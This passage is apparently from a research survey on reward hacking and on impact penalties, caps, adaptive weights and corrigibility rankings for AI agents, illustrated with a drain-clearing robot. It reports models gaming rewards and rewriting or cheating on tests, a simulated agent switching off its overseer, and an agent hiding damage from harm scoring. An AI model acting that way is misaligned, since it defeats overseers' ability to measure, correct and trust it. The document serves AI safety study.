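Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend. They trained models to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous ones, using a reward that strongly favoured refusal. The share of answers that exploited the reward fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. But 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than before this training. When the reward also checked the content of the answer, the share of exploitative answers at 32 billion parameters fell to 11.9%.

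The two results may differ because cheating was harder in one case than in the other. Even a small model can refuse every question, but finding a hole in a test program takes some skill. Greater ability helps a model do the task honestly as well as exploit it, and which effect is larger depends on the task. For an impact penalty, this suggests that the plans to worry about are those a weaker agent couldn't carry out.

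In other experiments, size made little difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with a weak AI grader. At every size, about 39% of the grader's newly awarded credits were undeserved at the first check, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned safety gridworlds into text. In a boat race that rewarded crossing arrows, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters both learned to step back and forth over one arrow, and they found this exploit so early that they never tried the intended route. They earned about 22 points by the visible reward and about 0 by a hidden score for completing laps.

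Training that reduces reward hacking in smaller models can also increase it in larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined methods that train a model to behave consistently when its input varies. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, these methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, they reduced it in no runs and raised it by 23% on average. The paper suggests that larger models carry out the exploit more coherently, so training for consistency strengthens it.

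Comparisons between commercial models don't show a single trend either. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 did so in 54% of cases on one set. But newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a similar test, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while three other models cheated 264 times between them. *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests, found smaller gaps for stronger models, though the gap never reached zero.

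Such models differ in training as well as ability, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, does not infer a general effect of scale from them. It cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its reward in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

### Changes within one training run

Following a single model through training avoids that difficulty. When Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of its answers that passed the faulty tests rose to 86%. The share that passed the full tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%.

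*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once as a system optimises a faulty reward more strongly. The theorem doesn't determine how sharp the reversal will be, and it covers stronger selection by a fixed model, not a model that acquires new abilities.

A model's behavior can change direction more than once during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models trained on coding problems first tried to rewrite the tests and failed. From about step 10 to step 25 they went back to solving the problems honestly, so an evaluation at step 20 would have tested them when they were most honest. They then returned to cheating with a method that worked, and this happened with all five random seeds.

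Beigi and colleagues found a way to predict some of this. They showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass a limited test, and how it would pass. Some versions of the model cheated less than 5% of the time but answered these questions well. Twenty training steps later, they were cheating 37% of the time. When the researchers switched to a correct reward partway through training, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still answer the questions. After they restored the faulty reward, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A designer who tested only the model's behaviour under the correct reward would have had no sign that it could still cheat.

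## Can the weight be set, or adjusted in use, so that errors stay harmless?

The usual way to find a safe weight, λ, is to start with it so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does useful work. A newer method keeps adjusting λ while the agent is in use, raising it whenever the agent causes harm. Both methods can correct errors that would make a fixed weight fail, but the first can miss the safe range, and the second reacts only after harm has happened.

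### Lowering the weight in steps

Armstrong and Levinstein warned that such a search might skip the safe range. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size and with other common tuning methods. Suppose the drain robot's designer starts at λ = 100 and subtracts 10 each time. At λ = 10, the robot still idles because the weight is above its safe range of 0.5 to 6. At the next weight, 0, it tears up the street. Steps of 5 would have worked, because the designer would have tried λ = 5.

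Turner advises starting from the impact of a trivially small act and allowing the agent that much more impact at each attempt. Suppose picking up a leaf has an impact of 0.1. None of the robot's plans earns more than 12, so at a weight of λ = 12/0.1 = 120, no plan with more impact than picking up a leaf can score higher than doing nothing. The designer then tries 12/0.2 = 60, 12/0.3 = 40 and so on. The robot first clears the drain on the 21st attempt, at a weight of about 5.7, which is near the top of the safe range.

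The steps get smaller as the search goes on. The first halves the weight, the second cuts it by a third, and the twentieth cuts it by about 5%. A buffer of 1 guarantees that the top of the safe range is at least twice its bottom, so the search can't skip the range, because no step more than halves the weight. But if the useful plan has 10,000 times the impact of the trivial act, the designer needs at least 10,000 attempts. A designer who is sure of the buffer could instead halve the weight every time, which would lower the drain robot's weight from 120 to 3.75 in five steps.

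### Errors that a search corrects

If idling has no reward and no impact, and the steps are small enough, the first plan the agent carries out is the one with the most task reward per unit of measured impact. This ratio is 6 for the careful plan and 0.92 for the drastic one. Multiplying every reward by ten, or halving every impact figure, changes both ratios by the same factor, so the careful plan still comes first. A search that starts at a high enough weight therefore corrects such scaling errors even if the designer doesn't know about them.

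The search also tolerates more mismeasurement than a fixed weight does. At λ = 2, the robot tears up the street if the measure understates the drastic plan's impact by more than 9. In a fine search, the error has to exceed 11, because the drastic plan earns more per unit of measured impact than the careful plan only if its measured impact is below 2. If the measure overstates the careful plan's impact by more than 2, a fixed weight of 2 leaves the drain blocked. A search continues to a lower weight, where the robot carries out the careful plan, unless that plan's measured impact exceeds 6.5, in which case the drastic plan comes first.

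All this assumes that the designer can recognise a harmful plan. Naiff and Goel doubt this, because an agent may know of long-term effects that its designers don't foresee. For example, if the robot flushes the blockage into the foundations of nearby houses, the drain runs well and the search appears to have succeeded.

If rewards grow after the search, or the agent finds a new plan, the designer has to start again from a high weight, but may not realize it.

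### Raising the weight after harm

Overman and Bayati deal with changing conditions by adjusting λ after every action in their language-model version of AUP. They take the rule from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, a method for controlling the average harm that a system's decisions cause. After each step, somebody or something scores the harm from 0 to 1, and the new weight is

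new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss is the harm score, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets how quickly the weight λ changes. (This α is unrelated to the buffer.) With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore offset one harmful step, so λ stays level when one step in twenty is harmful, which is the target rate.

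The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After steps 0 to t, the weight has moved by η times the total loss minus η × α × (t + 1), so

average loss = α + (final λ − λ₀) / (η × (t + 1))

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The average can be far above α only if the weight has risen a long way, and there is a limit to how far it can rise. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the system always takes its cautious default. At λ̄ or above, the system does no harm, so the weight falls. A single step can raise λ by at most η, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η. Putting that limit into the formula gives Overman and Bayati's bound:

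average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

The proof assumes that the default action is harmless in every situation and that every other action has a penalty above zero. It also assumes finitely many situations and actions, a starting weight no higher than λ̄ + η, and an exact harm score immediately after each step. It makes no assumption about which situations come up, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

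The penalty doesn't have to be accurate either. If the overseers whose ratings make up the penalty understate every figure by half, λ̄ doubles and the weight climbs further to reach it. The method therefore tolerates mismeasurement far better than a fixed weight does, as long as the designer only cares about the long-run rate of harm. But an agent can keep harm rare and still do its job badly. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, the harmless reaction releases more waste by mass than the poisonous one, so no weight makes the agent choose the harmless reaction. With α = 0.05, the weight would settle near the point where the plant shuts down. The plant would then release poison one day in twenty and stand idle the rest of the time.

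### How long the correction takes

With λ̄ = 10, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the bound exceeds α by 101/(t + 1). This excess is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 steps and falls to one point after 10,100. If every reward becomes ten times larger, λ̄ rises to 100 and the excess becomes 1001/(t + 1). The designer could restore the original excess by also multiplying η by ten, but would have to know how much the rewards had grown.

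Overman and Bayati show with a simple case that a slow start can happen. The system chooses between the default action and a harmful one that gains 10 and has a penalty of 1. It picks the harmful action at any weight below 10. At α = 0.05, the weight starts at zero and rises by 0.095 a step, so the system takes 106 harmful actions in a row before its first safe one. The table extends the case to other values.

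| λ̄ | η | Bound's excess over α after 1,000 steps | Harmful steps before the first safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 points | 106 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 points | 1,053 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.1 points | 106 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 points | 11 |

In the second row, the bound allows harm at all 1,000 steps, and harm does occur at all of them.

A larger η shortens the delay but makes the weight swing more widely. If the drain robot used η = 10, each torn-up street would raise λ by 9.5, well past the top of the safe range. The robot would then leave about eight drains blocked before it started clearing drains again.

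Too small an η can be dangerous. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy square, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The rule adjusted how strongly the robot's planner favoured keeping away from people. At η = 50 the robot hit someone, while at 100, 500 and 1,000 it crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. With no weight on avoiding people, the robot took under 9 seconds and hit someone, and with a fixed, cautious weight it never arrived. The test covered only one scene, so it doesn't establish what value of η would be safe elsewhere.

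### Errors in the harm score

Because the rule relies on the harm score, errors there replace errors in the impact measure as the main concern. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors do little damage if they average out to zero. For errors with a typical size of σ, they add

σ × √(2 × log(1/δ) / (t + 1))

to the bound, which then holds with probability 1 − δ. At σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.8 percentage points after 1,000 steps. A delay of up to D steps in reporting harm adds D/(t + 1), which also shrinks with time.

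Errors that consistently lean one way don't shrink over time. If they can be as large as σ at every step, the bound rises permanently by σ. The most likely error of this kind is a failure to notice harm. If the scoring catches only half of the harmful steps and the rule holds the detected rate at 5%, the true rate can settle at 10%. An agent that hides its damage would have the same effect, and a more capable agent could hide a larger share.

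### A weight that drifts out of the safe range

The rule lowers λ after every harmless step, even if the weight was right to begin with. Suppose the drain robot starts at λ = 2, in the middle of its safe range, with α = 0.05 and η = 0.1. It clears about 300 drains carefully while the weight falls to 0.5. Then it tears up a street, which raises the weight to about 0.59. It clears nineteen more drains carefully before tearing up another street. It continues to tear up one street for every twenty drains, exactly the rate the designer specified, although a fixed weight of 2 would have prevented all of this damage.

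After a long enough run without harm, the weight can become negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the default. A floor on the weight prevents this. Overman and Bayati used a floor of zero in a code-editing test, in which the rate of harm also stayed close to its target.

A designer could put the floor higher, at the best estimate of a safe weight. This doesn't weaken the bound as long as the floor is no higher than λ̄, because a floor can only raise the final weight above the unadjusted sum. With a floor of 2, the weight couldn't drift below the safe range while the drain robot's rewards stayed the same, so the robot would keep working carefully. If the rewards grew fivefold, the safe range would start at 2.5, and the robot would tear up six streets before the rule raised the weight past that point. After that, it would again destroy about one street in twenty.

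### Changing seasons and text games

Overman and Bayati compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where the risk keeps changing. An agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid inhabited by eight animal species, and it does harm when it enters a cell containing animals. Animals are common in summer and scarce in winter, and the seasons repeat every 50 steps. The default action is to stay put. Both methods used the same penalty, but fixed-weight AUP kept λ at 0.2, while Overman and Bayati's method adjusted λ to bring the harm rate towards 22.5%.

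To show how the agents behaved, the researchers ran both for 70 steps from the same starting arrangement in each season:

| Season | Method | Total harm to animals | Longest wait, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed weight | 88 | 24 |
| Summer | Adjusted weight | 61 | 14 |
| Winter | Fixed weight | 19 | 33 |
| Winter | Adjusted weight | 55 | 12 |

In summer, the adjusted agent did less harm and its longest wait was shorter. In winter, it did almost three times as much harm as the fixed-weight agent, while visiting 36 cells instead of 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since there were fewer animals in each cell and exploring brought more reward. That is reasonable if the designer really accepts harm on 22.5% of steps. Under this method, though, that figure is an allowance, and in a safer season the agent can use more of it instead of doing less harm. The rule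 also counted every step that hurt any animals as the same, regardless of how many were hurt.

Longer runs give a fairer comparison than these single journeys. Over five runs of 1,000 steps, the two agents did harm at nearly the same rate, on 22.5% of steps with the fixed weight and 22.9% with the adjusted one. The agent with the adjusted weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the other. Its harm rate also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3.

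The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available choices for reward, and five overseers based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, rated them on matters such as honesty and fairness. The default was the choice with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the system wasn't penalized for harm it couldn't avoid. The weight started at zero, and each game had ten runs of 100 steps.

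| Target | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

These rates are much closer to the targets than the theorem guarantees. Over 100 steps with η = 0.1, even a λ̄ of 1 would allow an excess of 11 percentage points. At the 15% target, the system lost no reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone* but about a fifth of its reward in *Pendragon Rising*. One weakness of the test is that Sonnet 4.5 also detected the violations, in separate calls, so the rule could not respond to harm that this model missed.

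### Catastrophes that happen once

Overman and Bayati's guarantee covers only a long-run rate, so they recommend combining the method with checks on individual actions to guard against rare catastrophes. In the pedestrian test, for example, the robot's target was to stay an average of at least two metres from the nearest person. It met that target even in the run where it hit somebody, with an average distance of 3.3 metres.

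Choosing a very small α doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the designer will accept one catastrophe in a million steps and sets α to 0.000001. With λ̄ = 10, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the excess in the bound takes 101 million steps to fall to that level, and the system could cause about a hundred catastrophes in that time. Starting at λ̄ would avoid these early catastrophes, but the designer would then have to know λ̄, or at least the weight B/κ that rules out every harmful action. Preventing the first catastrophe would again depend on an advance estimate that could be wrong.

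Counting minor harms as losses is more promising, because they then act as warnings. Suppose the drain robot has a fourth, rough plan, which cracks some paving, earns 8 and has an impact of 3. As λ falls, the rough plan starts to score higher than the careful one at 1, while the drastic plan doesn't score best until λ reaches 0.4. If cracked paving counts as harm, the rule keeps λ close to 1 and the robot never adopts the drastic plan of tearing up the street.

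This works because the measure ranks the plans correctly, so the mild harm happens first. But the measure understates the impact of the plan that flushes the blockage into the foundations, so that plan overtakes the careful plan at a weight of 3, long before the robot would crack any paving. The first harm that could lead to a higher weight is then the catastrophe.

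## Would a hard limit or a strict order of priorities tolerate more error?

A designer who can't tell which weight is safe could use a cap or a ranking instead of trading impact against reward. With a cap, the agent takes the most rewarding plan whose measured impact is below a fixed level, and with a ranking, it puts low impact before the task. A cap removes the errors that come from the size of the reward, and so does a ranking if the reward has a known limit. Both still depend on the impact measurements, and some errors in those measurements do more harm under a cap than under a penalty.

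### A cap on impact

A cap of 5 on impact rules out the drastic plan, which has an impact of 13. The drain robot can still choose the idle plan or the careful one, and it chooses the careful one because clearing the drain earns more reward. Multiplying every reward by five, or even five million, wouldn't change its choice, because rewards don't affect which plans are allowed.

Now suppose the measure gives the drastic plan an impact of 3. This is under the cap of 5, so the robot tears up the street to earn 12 instead of 6, whatever the plan's true impact. A penalty with λ = 2 also fails, since the drastic plan scores 6 and the careful plan 4. But with λ = 4, the robot chooses the careful plan, which scores 2 while the drastic plan scores 0. The penalty can still favor the careful plan because it subtracts three times as much for an impact of 3 as for an impact of 1, whereas the cap treats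 both the same.

The table shows what the robot does after each of several changes to the original example. The rough plan, which cracks some paving, has a reward of 8 and an impact of 3.

| Change | Penalty, λ = 2 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Careful | Careful |
| Rewards grow fivefold | Drastic | Careful |
| Careful plan has reward 2 and impact 4 | Idle | Careful |
| Measure gives the drastic plan 4.5 | Careful | Drastic |
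| Measure gives the drastic plan 3 | Drastic | Drastic |
| Every impact figure shrinks to a third | Careful | Drastic |
| Rough plan becomes available | Careful | Rough |

The cap rules out the drastic plan as long as the measure understates that plan's impact by less than 8. The penalty tolerates an error of 9 at the original rewards but only 3 once they have tripled, so the cap tolerates slightly less error at first and much more later. Lowering the cap to 2 would raise its tolerance to 11, but the robot would idle if the measure overstated the careful plan's impact by more than 1. With any cap between 1 and 13, the tolerances for understating the drastic plan's impact and overstating the careful plan's impact add up to 12.

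A designer could combine a cap of 5 with a penalty on impacts below it. This handles the rough plan. It also handles a drastic plan with a measured impact of 3 if λ is above 3 at the original rewards, or above 6 when the rewards double.

### The case for constraints

Machine-learning researchers have the same argument about requirements such as fairness or a limit on a model's size. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that designers should state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint (a level the system must meet) instead of adding it to the objective with a fixed coefficient.

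Their first reason is that no coefficient may give the right answer. In their example, the system picks a number x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). It should make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. As x rises, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the system should raise x until it reaches the limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = 0.52. A fixed penalty instead minimises

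cos x + c × sin x

| Coefficient c | Total at x = 0 | Total at x = 0.52 | Total at x = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 |

The total forms an arch for every c, so its lowest point is always at one end. With c below 1, the system ignores the limit. With c above 1, it picks x = 0 and gives up everything the limit would have allowed. The safe range is empty, as it was for the drain robot, though here the choice is continuous rather than among three plans.

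Their second reason is that tuning a coefficient takes repeated training. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. Finding a coefficient that brought the share in use within one percentage point of 50% took seven complete training runs. A poor coefficient did little harm in this case, though, because accuracy on the training data stayed above 99.9% in all seven.

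A fixed coefficient had a larger disadvantage in a second experiment. A classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed coefficients, up to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They then let the coefficient adjust itself during training and used the same 20 values for the speed of adjustment. At 15 of those speeds, the classifier reached 70% with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed coefficient that met the requirement. The self-adjusting coefficient usually settled at 1.83, between two adjacent fixed values, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked.

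The third reason is accountability. Anyone can see that raising a cap from 5 to 8 weakens the requirement. Lowering λ from 2 to 1.2 may weaken it as much, but it looks like routine tuning.

They also answer five counterarguments, three of which are practical: fixed penalties fit standard training methods, they often work well enough, and constrained problems can be hard to solve because training is noisy and may oscillate. Their general reply is that convenience doesn't justify softening a requirement that has to hold.

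The other two counterarguments bear more directly on impact. The first is that a penalty may suit the problem better when the quantity is a soft preference or a stand-in with no clear threshold. Impact is such a stand-in, and few designers could say what amount of it is unacceptable. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty so that a large enough reward could justify some impact, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, and a cap would rule that out. The second is that a system may meet a constraint on its training data and break it elsewhere. Ramirez and colleagues correctly reply that penalties have the same weakness, but that does not remove it.

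### Multipliers that adapt

The self-adjusting coefficient in these experiments is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training finds its value after the designer specifies a limit on the measured cost. The coefficient can't fall below zero, and it follows the same rule as Overman and Bayati's adjustable weight, with the measured cost replacing the harm score and the limit replacing the accepted rate of harm.

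In the drain example, this can go wrong even when the impact figures are correct. Suppose the limit is 5 and η, the speed of adjustment, is 0.01. Each torn-up street raises λ by 0.08, and each careful job lowers it by 0.04. Once λ reaches 0.5, where the two plans tie, the robot repeats a cycle of two careful jobs and one torn-up street. Its average impact is (1 + 1 + 13)/3 = 5, which exactly meets the limit.

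This is also the best the robot can do if the limit applies to average impact. Tearing up the street a third of the time earns an average of 8, compared with 6 for careful work every time. Constraints in safe reinforcement learning are usually of this kind, limiting expected total cost. An impact limit has to apply to each plan separately to rule out a catastrophe.

The basic rule can also fail to reach the right answer. On the cosine problem, it either swings around the answer or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues fixed this by damping the rule, so that the multiplier responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. With enough damping, the method found the right answer at every limit they tested.

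A slower problem is that the multiplier lags behind the agent's behaviour. It stays small for a while after violations begin, and it may still be large after they stop, which makes the agent too cautious. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a second correction that applies only while the agent is over the limit:

effective multiplier = λ + α × violation / (steepness² + a small constant)

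Steepness is how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the agent's policy, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the violation to remove. The correction gets weaker as steepness increases, so the agent doesn't overshoot. The addition provably leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, because it vanishes whenever the agent is within the limit.

The method was tested on nine simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot travels to a goal while avoiding hazards. The new method got back under the limit in an average of 3.1 training rounds, compared with 7.1 for a standard adaptive multiplier, and had 66 violations instead of 112. In a task with a four-legged robot, the two methods had almost the same number of violations (123 and 122), but the new one recovered in 5.2 rounds instead of 14. Both methods learn by breaking the limit and then correcting, which is tolerable in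 a simulator.

### When a finite penalty is exact

A fixed penalty can reproduce a cap if it applies only above a threshold, as Pandit and colleagues' penalty on harmful answers did. For the drain robot, with the threshold at the cap of 5, the score becomes

task reward − λ × max(impact − 5, 0)

The careful plan now scores 6 at every weight, and the drastic plan scores 12 − 8λ. The careful plan wins at any λ above 0.75, with no upper limit, because the penalty doesn't apply to plans under the cap. A designer can therefore choose a very large weight without making the robot idle. At λ = 100, the rewards could grow more than a hundredfold before the drastic plan won. Any λ above 1.25 also works when the careful plan has a reward of 2 and an impact of 4, a case in which no ordinary penalty works.

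Belouadah and colleagues describe when such a penalty gives exactly the same solutions as the constraint. If the penalty grows in proportion to the excess, its weight must be at least the value of the multiplier at the constrained solution. If the penalty is smooth, such as one that grows with the square of the excess, an exact match generally needs an infinite weight.

Suppose each unit of impact above the cap adds 3 to the robot's reward. A penalty of λ times the excess removes all reason to exceed the cap once λ is above 3. A penalty of λ times the excess squared is smaller than the added reward when the excess is tiny, so the robot always goes a little over. The excess that maximizes reward minus penalty is 3/(2λ), which is 0.15 at λ = 10 and 0.015 at λ = 100, but never zero. This may not matter much for impact, because a designer can set the cap slightly lower.

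Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties on the whole quantity and exempt penalties of this kind. But neither kind catches the drastic plan with a measured impact of 3. Its excess is zero, so its penalty is zero at every λ.

### Checking actions before they happen

A constraint can also be separate from the agent's objective. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to do the task and another to filter its actions. The filter estimates the worst harm that would follow from a proposed action if the robot then acted as safely as it could. If that harm is too great, the filter substitutes the nearest acceptable action. The task network trains with the filter in place but is rewarded only for the task, so it learns to work around the corrections.

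They prove that with a perfect filter this produces the best behaviour that meets the constraint, wherever meeting it is possible. They also state that a learned filter only approximates this, and that its estimates don't guarantee that an action is safe. Training creates a further risk for an impact cap, because if the filter wrongly passes a harmful but rewarding action, the reward will tend to reinforce that action in the task network.

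Unlike a plain cap, the filter still gives an answer when every action breaks the limit. An agent driving on a motorway might face this, since even doing nothing causes a crash. The filter is trained on a score that combines the size of its correction with λ times the predicted harm above the limit. When no action is acceptable, the predicted harm of the best-scoring action is at most D²/λ above the lowest possible, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. With D = 2 and λ = 100, this bound is 0.04.

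In simulation, a walking humanoid robot stayed clear of a protected area in 99.95% of cases and earned 97% as much reward as it did without the filter. When a hard push made it impossible to both stay upright and stay clear, the robot learned to fall away from the area.

### When a penalty can replace a veto

A filter or a cap acts as a veto, because a forbidden action stays forbidden however much reward it would earn. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, works out exactly when a penalty can do the same. The paper starts from the suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. Balogh reverses the roles, so that a "mother" network teaches a "child" network, which then has to choose between bringing thirsty people water and continuing its own task.

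The child learns to rate each action from 0 to 1 by its consequences for the other person. It may take only actions rated at least 0.5, or the highest-rated ones if none reaches 0.5. It chooses among these actions according to its own reward.

Suppose a designer replaces this veto by subtracting c from the value of every forbidden action. If the agent's own values can be anything from −M to M, the agent is certain to choose a permitted action only if

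c > 2M

The worst case is a forbidden action worth M when every permitted one is worth −M. With M = 10, the penalty has to exceed 20, because at exactly 20 the two can tie. If the values have no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough. In Balogh's example, bringing water earns 3, and penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 fail once the child's own task earns more than 13, 103 and 1,003 respectively.

A designer could also use a different finite substitute from the penalty, compressing all values so that permitted actions score between 1 and 2 and forbidden ones between 0 and 1, while keeping the order within each group. No reward could then make a forbidden action score higher than a permitted one.

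All of these methods rely on the ratings to put each action on the correct side of the line. The correct ratings in Balogh's world are 1 for no harm, 0.2 for leaving a request unanswered too long and 0 for giving someone poisoned water. Balogh proves that the veto always selects the least harmful action available if every rating is off by less than 0.1. That is half the gap between 0.2 and 0, and this gap matters when every available action is harmful.

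A consistent bias can exceed this tolerance. Suppose a fraction f of the training weight comes from a source that rates everything 1. The rating for an unanswered request then moves towards 0.2 + 0.8f, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. The trained network crossed the threshold at a value of f within 0.003 of this prediction. For the veto, this error is like measuring a drastic plan's impact as 3, and no limit on reward would help.

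The ratings must also cover everything the designer wants to protect. In a separate simulation, the child could switch the mother off during training, and the ratings didn't count this as harm. When the child's own task earned twice as much as bringing water, it frequently switched the mother off in all five runs in which she cut short its harmful attempts. With the veto in place, trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, but the simulated world was small enough for 27 ratings to cover every situation.

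### Ranking low impact above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a ranking to design a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Keep impact low, as measured by a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything.
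5. Do the task, with a reward between −B and B.

In a strict ranking, a lower objective only breaks ties among the higher ones. Nayebi achieves the same effect with a weighted sum, using weights α₁ to α₅ that are far enough apart. For impact to outrank the task, the condition is

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) × α₅

where |c_min| is the smallest impact the measure can record other than zero. The reasoning matches Balogh's. Choosing a more disruptive option can gain at most 2B in task reward and must cost at least |c_min| in impact. With B = 10 and |c_min| = 0.1, α₄ has to be more than 200 times α₅. In the terms used for penalties, the ratio α₄/α₅ is λ, so the ranking amounts to a penalty with a weight above 200.

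If B grows to 50, the ratio has to exceed 1,000. The ranking therefore holds only while rewards stay within the B the designer planned for. If the measure can record an impact as small as 0.001, the ratio has to exceed 20,000 even at B = 10. If an estimate can take any value, there is no smallest impact, so no finite ratio is large enough.

Such a high weight also stops ordinary work that has any measured impact. The drain robot's rewards differ by at most 12 and its smallest impact above zero is 1, so impact outranks the task once λ exceeds 12. But the robot already idles at any weight above 6. Nayebi's proof assumes that the agent always has an option with no impact. If an agent can't avoid some impact, its designer would need to count only the impact above an allowance, and the ranking would then ignore any impact below it, as a cap does.

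### How much error the ranking tolerates

Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. Failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or having any impact. For a single decision,

chance of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

Model error is the largest difference between the learned score and the true one. Planning error is how far the agent falls short of the best possible true score. The constant C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, one for each kind of failure. The margin for impact is |c_min| × α₄ − 2B × α₅.

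With B = 10, |c_min| = 0.1 and weights of 800, 600, 400, 300 and 1, the impact margin is 30 − 20 = 10, the other two margins are 480 each, and C is about 0.104. If the planning error and the model error are each 0.1, the chance of failure is at most 0.104 × 0.5, or about 5%.

A model error of 0.1 is hard to achieve because the learned score multiplies the impact estimate by 300. Even if the other four objectives were perfect, the impact estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.0003. Raising the weight α₄ helps only up to a point, since it also multiplies the error. If the impact estimate is off by e, the resulting model error can add as much as 120e to the bound on impact failures at α₄ = 300, and as much as 43e at 3,000. This maximum never falls below 40e, so keeping it below 1% requires e to be below 0.00025 however large the weight is.

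The planning error also depends on the model error, because Nayebi defines it by the true score, which the agent doesn't have. An agent that plans perfectly by the learned score can still fall short of the best true score by up to twice the model error.

Theorem 3 extends a much weaker form of the result to agents that make a series of decisions. An early choice can affect every later reward, so the safety margins have to outweigh all the discounted later rewards combined. Nayebi shows that larger weights can achieve this only if the discount factor γ is below |c_min|/(2 + |c_min|). With |c_min| = 0.1, that bound is about 0.048, so a reward one step away would count for less than 5% of its value. Turner and colleagues' gridworld agents used a γ of 0.996. For values of γ above the bound, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards.

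The bound also grows quickly with the number of decisions, because it includes the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each decision. At γ = 0.04, the sum is 651 for three decisions and about 407,000 for five. Unless the errors are tiny, the bound soon exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

Creating subagents can defeat an ordinary AUP penalty. The theorem covers agents that create subagents, but it assumes that every subagent inherits the same five objectives, so it doesn't apply to an agent that can build a subagent without them.

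The paper's abstract describes the tolerated error as a mean-squared error, an average that researchers report after testing a model on data. But the theorem requires the learned score to be within the stated error of the true score after every possible history (every sequence of states, observations, messages and actions). A low mean-squared error doesn't guarantee this, because the average can stay tiny even if one plan in 10,000 has a badly wrong impact figure.

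The theorem formally covers plans outside the training data, because "every possible history" includes them, but it doesn't show that the score is accurate for them. The designer would have to establish that separately. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation. The ranking would protect the street from the drain robot's plan to flush the blockage into the foundations only if the impact estimate were already accurate for that plan, which no one had thought of.
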